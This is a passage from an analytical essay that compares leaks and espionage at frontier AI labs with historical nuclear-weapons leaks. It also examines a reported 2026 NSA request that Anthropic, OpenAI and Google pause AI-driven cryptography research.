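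Prosecutors have not settled on a motive for the Saudi engineer accused of planting a recording device at OpenAI. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes a filing that suggests he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. A member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. His lawyer says prosecutors admit they have found no new evidence for either motive. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he is charged with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with theft of trade secrets or espionage.

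In November a judge released the former OpenAI engineer on a $1 million bond, citing a lack of evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (*Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, The Jerusalem Post). Prosecutors then asked the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi officials (*Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, KQED, 2026). Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

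### Known leaks from weapons programs

The best-known cases come from Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs.

| Person or case | What got out, and how | When officials noticed | What followed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, 1945 | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb; the physicist gave it to a Soviet courier | 1949 | He confessed in 1950 and served nine years of a 14-year sentence | Ideology |
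| Theodore Hall, from 1944 | Information about the same bomb; the young physicist approached the Soviets himself | About 1950 | The FBI questioned him, but prosecutors never charged him | Ideology |
| David Greenglass, 1945 | Sketches of bomb components; the Army machinist passed them through his family's contacts | 1950 | He received 15 years; his testimony helped to convict Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the government executed | Ideology, with some money |
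| A 1956 weapons report | A technical report on hydrogen bombs; officials declassified it by mistake and put it in the Los Alamos public library | 1979, when a researcher found it | Officials took it off the shelves | Carelessness |
| Mordechai Vanunu, 1986 | Photographs and descriptions of Israel's secret nuclear plant; the former technician gave them to a British newspaper | Shortly before publication | Israeli agents abducted him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years | Protest |
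| The W88 warhead, by 1995 | Design details of an American submarine warhead; China obtained them by an unknown route | 1995, when the CIA received a Chinese document containing them | Investigators never established who was responsible | Unknown |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, though the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The device closely followed the American plutonium bomb that Fuchs had described, but Soviet scientists checked the information and still had to produce the plutonium. Historians often estimate that spying saved them a year or two. If that estimate is right, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb later without the Los Alamos leaks, which fits Groves's view that such secrets were a matter of relative speed.

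Fuchs was a communist who had fled Nazi Germany. British security officials had an old report of his politics, but they cleared him for secret work more than once because they considered the risk small and his skills valuable. The Americans relied on the British assurance when he came to work on the bomb. By the time he arrived at Los Alamos, he had been passing secrets to the Soviets since 1941.

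The threat of punishment didn't deter Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass. American law allowed the death penalty for wartime espionage, and all three knew they were breaking the most serious secrecy rules of the war. Compartmentalization did little to hinder Fuchs and Hall, the two physicists, because the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss one another's work at regular meetings. He thought the bomb would take longer otherwise. Frontier labs face a similar choice between secrecy and speed when they decide who may read an internal forum.

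### Which causes buy-in could prevent

Fuchs worked hard on the bomb and believed in building it. He did not accept that the United States and Britain should keep it from the Soviet Union, then their ally. Hall, who was 19 when he approached the Soviets, later said he had feared what an American monopoly on atomic weapons might lead to. Buy-in could have prevented both leaks, but only if the two men had accepted the decision about who should have the secret as well as the value of the work. Similarly, a lab researcher might believe in her company's mission but think that no single country should control superintelligence.

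It is also hard to tell from outside whether a researcher sincerely accepts secrecy rules. Colleagues took Fuchs for a dedicated and discreet scientist. A security officer who interviewed him would have heard the same answers that a sincere researcher would give.

Nobody has publicly identified anyone at an AI lab who, like Fuchs, spied out of conviction. Money seems to have been the more usual motive in the technology industry. Ding hoped to get rich from a start-up. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced the indictment of three engineers over files from Google and other companies. Some of the files allegedly went to Iran, but the indictment doesn't prove the engineers' motives. Someone who thinks her employer's secrecy is fair may be slower to take a bribe, but a large enough offer could still persuade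 her. A person who needs money may never have thought about whether the secrecy was justified.

Agreeing with the rules would have done little to prevent the mistakes. The Anthropic employees who left draft announcements in a searchable store presumably agreed that the drafts should stay private, since they were planning the announcement. People who believe in a rule may be more willing to put up with tedious checks, but a system that blocks publication until a second person approves it would help more. Careful officials make such errors too, as the weapons report in the Los Alamos library showed. The report turned up during the court fight over The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article, when the government was arguing that such information was dangerous.

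Employees' attitudes matter even less when outsiders break in, though a loyal colleague may report something odd. They don't matter at all for distillation, which needs no leak because it trains a new model on an existing model's answers. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports the White House's view that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, notes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such attacks. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted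 from American models. If so, the largest loss may have come through the labs' products, which any paying customer can question, without any employee breaking a promise of secrecy.

Buy-in could most obviously prevent leaks made in protest, because a protester has by definition rejected the secrecy. Vanunu wanted Israelis and the world to know about an arsenal that his government would not discuss. More vetting might have excluded him, but only a different disclosure policy would have removed his reason to act. Whoever posted LLaMA's weights may also have wanted to make a point about openness, but nobody has publicly confirmed who it was or why they did it.

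Researchers' acceptance of secrecy therefore matters most for leaks motivated by ideology or protest, which account for four of the six weapons cases and at most one or two of the lab cases. Company secrecy may provoke fewer people to leak. A researcher who dislikes what her lab is hiding can join another lab or give an interview, and most of the protesters at AI companies have done something like that without revealing technical secrets. If the government classified the same research, it would take over some of the lab's secrets and also face the kinds of grievances that led Hall and Vanunu to leak. But the labs are also young, and some ideological leaks may not have been discovered yet, since the weapons programs' ideological spies took years to come to light.

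### Why counting leaks misleads

Comparing the labs' eight cases in under four years with the weapons programs' six over half a century is nearly useless, although it makes the labs look much worse. This is partly because both lists are selections and the numbers of people and years differ so much.

Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees has five known leaks in four years, and a weapons agency with 20,000 employees has ten in fifty years. The agency has twice as many known leaks, but the lab has one for every 4,000 person-years of work and the agency one for every 100,000, so the lab's known rate is 25 times higher. If the public has learned of half the lab's leaks but only one in twenty of the agency's, the true rates are one per 2,000 person-years at the lab and one per 5,000 at the agency, and the lab's is only two and a half times higher. Nobody knows the real detection rates, and they could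 easily reverse the result.

Detection depends heavily on how a secret gets out. Someone who posts weights on the internet reveals the leak by doing so, while a spy tries to hide it. Investigators caught Fuchs and identified Hall mainly because a Soviet error in producing cipher keys had let American code-breakers read some wartime Soviet messages. The public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s. In 2019, historians revealed another Soviet spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, more than seventy years after he worked there.

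No comparable set of messages has exposed spies at AI labs. Fuchs was identified four years after his main disclosure at Los Alamos, and on the same timetable a spy who began at a lab in 2024 might remain unknown until 2028. In 2024 a security official at one lab told a colleague that he wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work, according to The Washington Times (2024), citing Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI. The official was assuming that a thief would reveal what it had stolen, but a government with a lab's methods might well use them only in secret, or mix them with its own so that nobody could recognise them.

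Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the leaks they do discover. News of a breach can frighten customers, lower the share price and show other attackers where to look. OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion from the public for over a year. Since then, American securities rules have required listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and Anthropic became subject to them when it listed its shares. But the company itself decides what matters, and a stolen training method may not seem important enough. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. Governments hide their losses too. The CIA received the Chinese document about the W88 in 1995, but the public did not hear about it until 1999.

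The secrets also stay valuable for different lengths of time. The LLaMA weights were soon of little use to anyone with access to newer models, and a draft announcement is worthless once the company has announced the product. The plutonium bomb's design was still valuable to the Soviet Union four years after Fuchs handed it over. But some weapons secrets are declassified before the person who leaked them is convicted. In 1985 the physicist Peter Lee told Chinese scientists about classified American research that used lasers to imitate nuclear explosions. Officials declassified that research in 1993, and in 1997 Lee pleaded guilty to disclosing it. He seems to have acted partly out of sympathy for colleagues in a poor country, a motive that doesn't fit well under any of the usual causes.

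### Do governments keep secrets better than firms?

Many people who think about AI risk expect that they do. With so little data, they argue mostly from governments' capabilities and firms' incentives.

Like Aschenbrenner, they point to the state's power to investigate and imprison people. A company can usually only fire an employee and sue, and a foreign competitor may treat a lawsuit as a business expense. A company also has little reason to spend more on guarding a secret than the secret earns, and security is easy for managers to cut because its benefits are invisible. Officials tend to set up protections first and then decide what to protect. They often keep information secret for 25 years or more, which is longer than most companies survive.

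Governments are also practised at deception. If an enemy learns that a spy plane can fly at ten kilometres but has also received planted reports of five, eight and fifteen, it still has to work out which figure is true. A company can rarely plant false information on the same scale.

These points are plausible, but each has a weakness. The threat of prison doesn't deter people who value their cause more than they fear punishment, as the Los Alamos spies did. Deception works best for facts that an enemy cannot test. A rival that receives four versions of a training method can try all four on a small model and keep the best, so false reports would only waste some of its computing time. Computer break-ins threaten states as well as companies, even at facilities isolated from the internet. In about 2010 the Stuxnet worm damaged equipment at one such facility, an Iranian uranium plant.

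The historical record is also biased in favour of governments. Historians eventually wrote about the great technical secrets that states kept, but hardly anyone will have heard of a process that a small manufacturer has kept between two employees for forty years. Governments also classify a great deal that nobody else wants, which is easy to keep secret. A fair comparison would look at secrets that a capable rival was actively trying to steal, and states have lost some of those, including information about the atomic bomb and the W88 warhead.

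Still, the incentive argument seems right for frontier AI. A lab loses some revenue if a foreign army steals its methods, but most of the harm falls on other people. The lab will therefore tend to spend too little on preventing such theft, even if its staff sincerely accept the rules.

### RAND's five security levels

Asking what it takes to stop a particular attacker may be more useful than asking whether governments or firms keep secrets better. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND tried to answer the first question for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should probably stop.

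| Level | Attacker it should stop | Roughly what that attacker can spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | A few weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
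| 5 | A leading state that has made the theft a top priority | A thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Protection against amateurs needs little more than ordinary good practice. At the higher levels, a lab has to store its weights in very few places, limit which programs and people can use them, and assume that some of its own staff and suppliers work for the attacker. RAND did not think any lab could reach level five, the highest, at the time, and expected that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies. Aschenbrenner's anonymous expert described much the same problem. The industry task force is trying to prove that private companies can reach level five.

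Labs don't publish enough for outsiders to place them confidently on this scale. Anthropic came closest in May 2025, when it tightened security for a new model. It said the measures should stop most attackers who were not working for a state, but that sophisticated insiders and states specifically targeting the company were out of scope. That puts its stated aim slightly short of RAND's level three. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended level four for a model that could fully automate AI research, and lower levels for less dangerous ones. Both documents describe what the companies intended, and their defences may have improved or fallen short since.

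One of Anthropic's measures limits how much data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. This slows theft because weights are large. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and a thief could remove only ten gigabytes a day without raising an alarm, the theft would take 200 days. The limit would not protect a method that fits on one page. Someone with a $14 recorder could still take the best ideas from a lab that had reached RAND's level five, because RAND's levels are about weights.

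### Spies, witnesses and tented offices

Foreign intelligence services now have good reason to spy on AI labs. In July 2026, several former American officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the government was not doing enough to protect the labs, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, who advised President George W. Bush on homeland security, said Chinese intelligence would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because the government had moved resources from tracking Chinese spies to fighting terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

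This complicates the case for handing the labs' secrets to the state, because that case rests largely on the state's skill at catching spies. The witnesses said the American government had the powers but had not yet used enough of them for this task. According to Defense One, the White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework as it has for quantum technology. Former officials may also have some professional interest in larger budgets for their old field. But they were urging the agencies to protect private companies, which the government could do without owning the companies' research.

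AI labs have hired people who used to do security and intelligence work for the state. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

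Some labs have also restricted access within their offices. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" that only some employees may enter. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. These are private versions of the sealed rooms and need-to-know rules of classified work. They make company secrecy considerably stricter than the kind Aschenbrenner complained about in 2024, when The Washington Times reported that some people took their laptops to Starbucks to work on AI models.

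Vetting is harder for a company to copy. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might put pressure on employees after they joined, which no hiring check could detect. An engineer might be honest when she is hired and receive a threat against her parents two years later. She may report it if she trusts her employer, but may keep quiet if she expects the security team to treat her as a suspect.

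Suspicion based on nationality could make a lab less safe. It is also a poor guide to who will leak, since Hall and Greenglass were both born in New York. Investigators looking for the source of the W88 leak focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling data, and the judge apologised to him. Prosecutors never charged him with giving the design to China. Some Asian-American academic groups responded by urging scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses at a House hearing in June described decades of technology theft, while some speakers cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Frontier labs employ many Chinese researchers and would have trouble replacing them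 if suspicion drove them away.

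## The NSA's intervention in cryptography research at AI labs in 2026

In 2026 the NSA asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause their AI-powered cryptography research. This is the closest available test of how lab researchers respond to state secrecy, because the state was restricting work they were already doing. The test is imperfect because the agency only made a request and, as far as outsiders know, has not classified any of the labs' discoveries.

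### How the pause became public

The Information published the first press report of a pause, *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, on 30 November. Anthropic had already been holding back for more than a month. The other dates come mainly from VandeHei, the Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), and Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), which summarises a New York Times article.

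| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From the summer | The labs and the administration talk privately about AI's unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption |
| October | Anthropic pauses its AI-powered cryptography research |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes almost to a standstill; in the middle of the month, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, tells researchers to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break encryption |
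| 30 November | The Information reports Chen's instruction |
| 2 December | The NSA and two other government bodies urge organisations to move at once to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand quantum computers |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announce that they separately found weaknesses in existing encryption |
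| 6 December | VandeHei reveals the private talks; Reuters reports Google's pause and the rules the NSA is considering |

Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources and came out within a week, so some of it is probably wrong. The accounts already conflict. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) puts the order to stop in the same week as the public warning, which can't be right if Anthropic paused in October. Reuters' sources said all three labs had paused, but VandeHei could not tell whether they all had.

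"Pause" may also be too strong a word. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, OpenAI continued some cryptography work but told staff not to ask its models cryptography questions or use them for their own open-ended research. It reportedly moved its research on breaking encryption to a "need to know" basis. Most researchers therefore seem to have stopped while a few carried on.

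The reason Chen gave his staff was that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He compared the danger to two flaws in the programming language PHP that had forced some organisations to take their websites offline in October. The published accounts of his message don't mention the NSA. If he left the agency out, some of OpenAI's researchers may have followed a government request for weeks while thinking it was the company's safety policy. In that case, their obedience wouldn't be evidence that they accept state secrecy.

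### The rules under consideration

According to Reuters, the NSA has shown the companies three proposed rules:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI code-breaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI already do much of what the last two rules would require. They said in their joint statement that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and were adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The clearance rule would be a much bigger change, because it would let the government decide who may do the research.

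Reuters could not find out whether the NSA wants its proposals to become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has usually controlled the spread of American cryptography. Officials often require clearances for private employees who do sensitive government work, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Existing classification law does not clearly cover research that a company pays for itself. The government last tried to restrict cryptography this severely in the 1990s, when its effort to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs eventually failed.

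The limits on customers would affect people who have promised nothing to the NSA and nothing to the lab beyond its terms of use, such as a university cryptographer who wants to test a new cipher with a commercial model. She could instead use a model whose weights anyone can download, since its developer can't control what she asks it. A criminal could do the same, so the limits would be a weak barrier once downloadable models are good enough.

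### What executives and researchers said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the government. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". He said that how such work is done and "who sees what when" is "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make". But he also called encryption "a little bit of special case", so he was not conceding that officials should decide who sees OpenAI's training methods. Agreeing also hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because its two main American competitors had paused as well.

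The joint statement is less deferential. Anthropic and OpenAI were complying with the pause, but they argued politely that it should not last. They wrote that they had stressed to the government the need to move "responsibly and quickly", and that American labs are not the only ones doing research. They defended looking for weaknesses as best practice, because people trust an encryption system only after it has survived repeated attempts to break it. They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, who wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

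The researchers' views are known only through Reuters' two anonymous sources, who said that AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated. One complained that leading American firms were almost at a standstill just as attention had turned to weaknesses in old algorithms. This source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when Chinese models were by some estimates only 90 days behind. No cryptographers at the three labs seem to have commented under their own names by 7 December. Their confidentiality agreements would make that risky, so their silence does not show that they agree with the pause.

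These complaints are mostly about having to stop work. A cryptographer may accept that she must not publish an attack on a cipher that banks use, and still resent an order not to look for more attacks. Ordinary company secrecy lets her continue her research as long as she keeps the results inside the lab. If the NSA had asked researchers only to keep their results secret, they might have been much less frustrated.

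Secrecy is also unusually easy for researchers to accept in cryptography. They already expect to warn a system's maintainers before publishing an attack on it, and the need for secrecy ends once everyone has replaced the weak encryption. Secrecy about a better way to train models has no such end date, and publishing the method does not directly expose anyone's bank account. Researchers who accept secrecy about weak encryption might well refuse if the NSA asked them to keep quiet about training methods.

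### Foreign researchers and their own discoveries

One complaint is about classification itself. Reuters' other source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Under the proposed rules, the labs, which employ experts from all over the world, would have to seek exemptions or restrict important research to American staff.

In a similar case earlier in 2026, the Trump administration briefly banned foreigners from accessing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, "including some of its inventors", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Those employees had presumably signed the same confidentiality agreement as their American colleagues, but that did not exempt them from the ban.

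When a company lab restricts a result to people who need it for their work, the person who discovered it will normally be one of them, whatever her citizenship. Under a clearance rule, she could lose access to her own discovery even if her employer trusted her completely and she had kept every promise. A researcher could reasonably object to this without objecting to secrecy or to the military. An American colleague might object on her behalf, or because the project needs her.

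This may be the best evidence in the episode that researchers would accept one regime and reject the other, though it comes from a single anonymous source describing what might happen.

### Critics outside the labs

Outside critics mostly argue that the restrictions would not work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He also doubted the NSA's motives, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. According to Wheatley, he said outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge.

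*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives two historical reasons for this distrust. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government would have held spare keys. Computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned it. In 2013, documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden exposed the agency's secret efforts to weaken encryption. The NSA had influenced an official standard for generating the random numbers used to make encryption keys, and the standards agency later withdrew the affected algorithm.

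The second case is more damaging because the NSA weakened a standard that Americans used and their government recommended. A lab cryptographer who knows this history has good reason to ask what the agency would do if it saw her results first.

In 2026, however, the NSA has so far acted mostly as a defender. It told organisations to replace the weak encryption, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than even the companies had expected. An agency that only wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had little reason to warn its targets. The NSA may still have mixed motives, because organisations will take years to replace their encryption, and it may be able to use what it has learned in the meantime.

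VandeHei calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". Mowshowitz (2026) is more sardonic in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, describing a national strategy that consists of a pause and "a series of cryptic announcements about unknown breakthroughs". Both descriptions seem fair, because the government had a good reason to act quickly, but the public still cannot judge whether it acted well.

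### Who agreed to the pause

The NSA asked the companies, which then instructed their staff. A cryptographer at OpenAI who kept asking a model forbidden questions would have disobeyed her employer, which could dismiss her, but she would not obviously have broken any law. Her duty to comply still came from her employment contract, even though the company gave the instruction at the request of an intelligence agency that may never have spoken to her.

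This arrangement gave the government most of what a classification order would have achieved, without requiring it to show that it had the authority to issue one. The pause was also harder for researchers to challenge in court than an order would have been. But some researchers might prefer the arrangement because it spared them security clearances, lifelong promises to the state and the threat of prison.

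The companies' consent is harder to judge. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, and they had reason to be careful because their customers and their own systems depend on the same encryption. But they were not dealing with the government as equals. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. A company can refuse an NSA request, but it has strong reasons to agree if it expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model.

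The pause also weakened researchers' main protection against an employer's bad rules, the freedom to work for a competitor. A cryptographer who disliked Anthropic's pause in October could perhaps have gone to Google or OpenAI, but by the end of November she would have found much the same restriction at both. She could still go to a university or a company abroad, but would lose access to the unreleased models that had made her discoveries possible. Forethought's argument for keeping several separate projects assumes that they won't all adopt the same rule at once, but on cryptography a single agency got them to do so within about two months.

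### Confidential testing of new models

The cryptography pause grew out of a broader arrangement for government review of models before their public release. President Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, made early government access voluntary. In early August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the administration called in executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers and told them that the government would review new models for dangerous uses. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A lawsuit seeks details of the testing.

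It isn't clear why the government keeps so much of this secret. Descriptions of how to misuse a model obviously need protecting, but the number of models that officials have rejected and the standard they applied seem much safer to publish. Dennis Thompson's minimum condition for democratic secrecy was that the public should know a secret exists. Until recently, the public did not know the extent of this testing, and the companies, which did know, also kept quiet about it.

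Researchers probably care which agency does the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency that most of the AI professionals in the 2020 CSET survey viewed favourably. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for the leading labs and notes that they publish comparisons of Chinese and American models. The letter also cites a Wall Street Journal report from June that the White House was reining in the testing unit as national security concerns grew.

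The NSA has more of the skills needed to test a model's code-breaking, but it publishes much less. According to the New York Times report that Faisal summarises, the agency has spent months running its own AI-driven tests of encryption standards and has closely guarded the results. Oreskovic (2026) remarks in *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* that the industry does not have much trust in the agency.

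### What leaked and what held

The labs and the government kept their talks secret from the summer until early December, even though people outside were already alarmed. In early October, OpenAI had published a large set of mathematical results. *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026) quotes a security expert at Johns Hopkins University who responded, "We might lose public key cryptography." This kind of encryption lets two computers communicate securely without having shared a key beforehand.

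The secrecy failed in stages. Employees posted vague hints on social media, and some researchers claimed to have seen the findings, according to The Information. *Cryptography researchers form new group* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that by 29 November speculation was common enough that cryptographers had formed a new group. The Information obtained Chen's internal message, which suggests that someone at OpenAI leaked it. The New York Times and Reuters then learned about the NSA's request and its proposed rules from people familiar with them.

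We can't tell whether the people who leaked the NSA's proposals worked for the labs or for the government. The NSA had shared the proposals with the companies, so people on either side could have leaked them. Any secret shared by a state and several companies has this weakness, because each new participant adds people who might talk and makes it harder to find out who did.

The leaks were almost entirely about decisions. They revealed who had paused, who had asked them to and what rules might follow, but not how to carry out the attacks. As in earlier disclosures from AI labs, people seem to have talked about what powerful organisations were doing but did not disclose the dangerous technical details. The methods have apparently stayed secret for at least two months, and probably longer, although the researchers were not generally required to hold clearances. This is moderately good evidence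 that company secrecy can protect a small and obviously dangerous secret for a short time, though a foreign spy could have copied the work without the public knowing.

Partial secrecy caused its own problems. Rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA, one of the most widely used forms of public-key encryption. According to Faisal, the Financial Times later reported that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites and online banking. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20 percent of its value after the disclosures. Investors might have panicked anyway, but they had to guess which systems were weak and by how much, because the official warning did not say.

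### Two separate discoveries

Anthropic and OpenAI say they discovered cryptographic weaknesses independently of each other. A mathematical weakness is an objective secret, meaning that others can discover it without being told, so this matters more to whether it stays secret than anything the companies' employees have signed.

Three American labs told the government about progress on this mathematics, and two have announced weaknesses. If that record is a very rough guide, and any lab with similar models has a two-in-three chance of finding a weakness, the chance that two more such labs would both fail is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11 percent. The real chance of failure could be much higher, because three labs are a tiny sample and the two successful ones may not have found the same weakness. Their discoveries also may not have been fully independent, since the companies hire each other's staff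 and use similar methods. But the figure would have to be very wrong before anyone could count on the secret lasting for years.

It may need to last that long. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, though they had expected this to take several years. Many banks and hospitals will be slower. Anthropic's pause suggests that at least some of the findings existed by October 2026. If Chinese labs are three to seven months behind, they could have comparable models between January and May 2027. They are probably further behind unreleased models, and VandeHei reports that actually breaking encryption would take a great deal of computing power, which they have less of. Even so, rivals may well find the weaknesses before everyone has stopped using the old encryption.

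Competing labs also disagree about what is safe to publish. Chen had told OpenAI's researchers to keep its models away from lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. Free Press Journal reports that on the day his instruction became public, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, with results from unreleased Claude models. Anthropic said the papers had no practical consequences for today's security, and according to the joint statement, they are unrelated to the weaknesses the labs are withholding. Anthropic may have been right to publish, but OpenAI's caution achieves little if a competitor explores the same area and releases the results. This is a good argument for having one body decide for all the labs, though it would be stronger if that body could also decide for labs in China.

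Whether the pause makes sense depends largely on how an adversary is most likely to learn about the weaknesses. Intelligence officials told VandeHei that they feared China might steal the labs' work. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. Nobody can steal a discovery that the labs haven't made, so pausing protects the public if theft is the main danger. If adversaries are more likely to find the weaknesses independently, pausing gives up the head start that would let defenders learn which systems to replace first. Theft seems the greater risk over the next few months, while the labs are still improving their security and foreign models are behind. Over several years independent discovery seems more likely, so a short pause is much easier to justify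 than a permanent rule.
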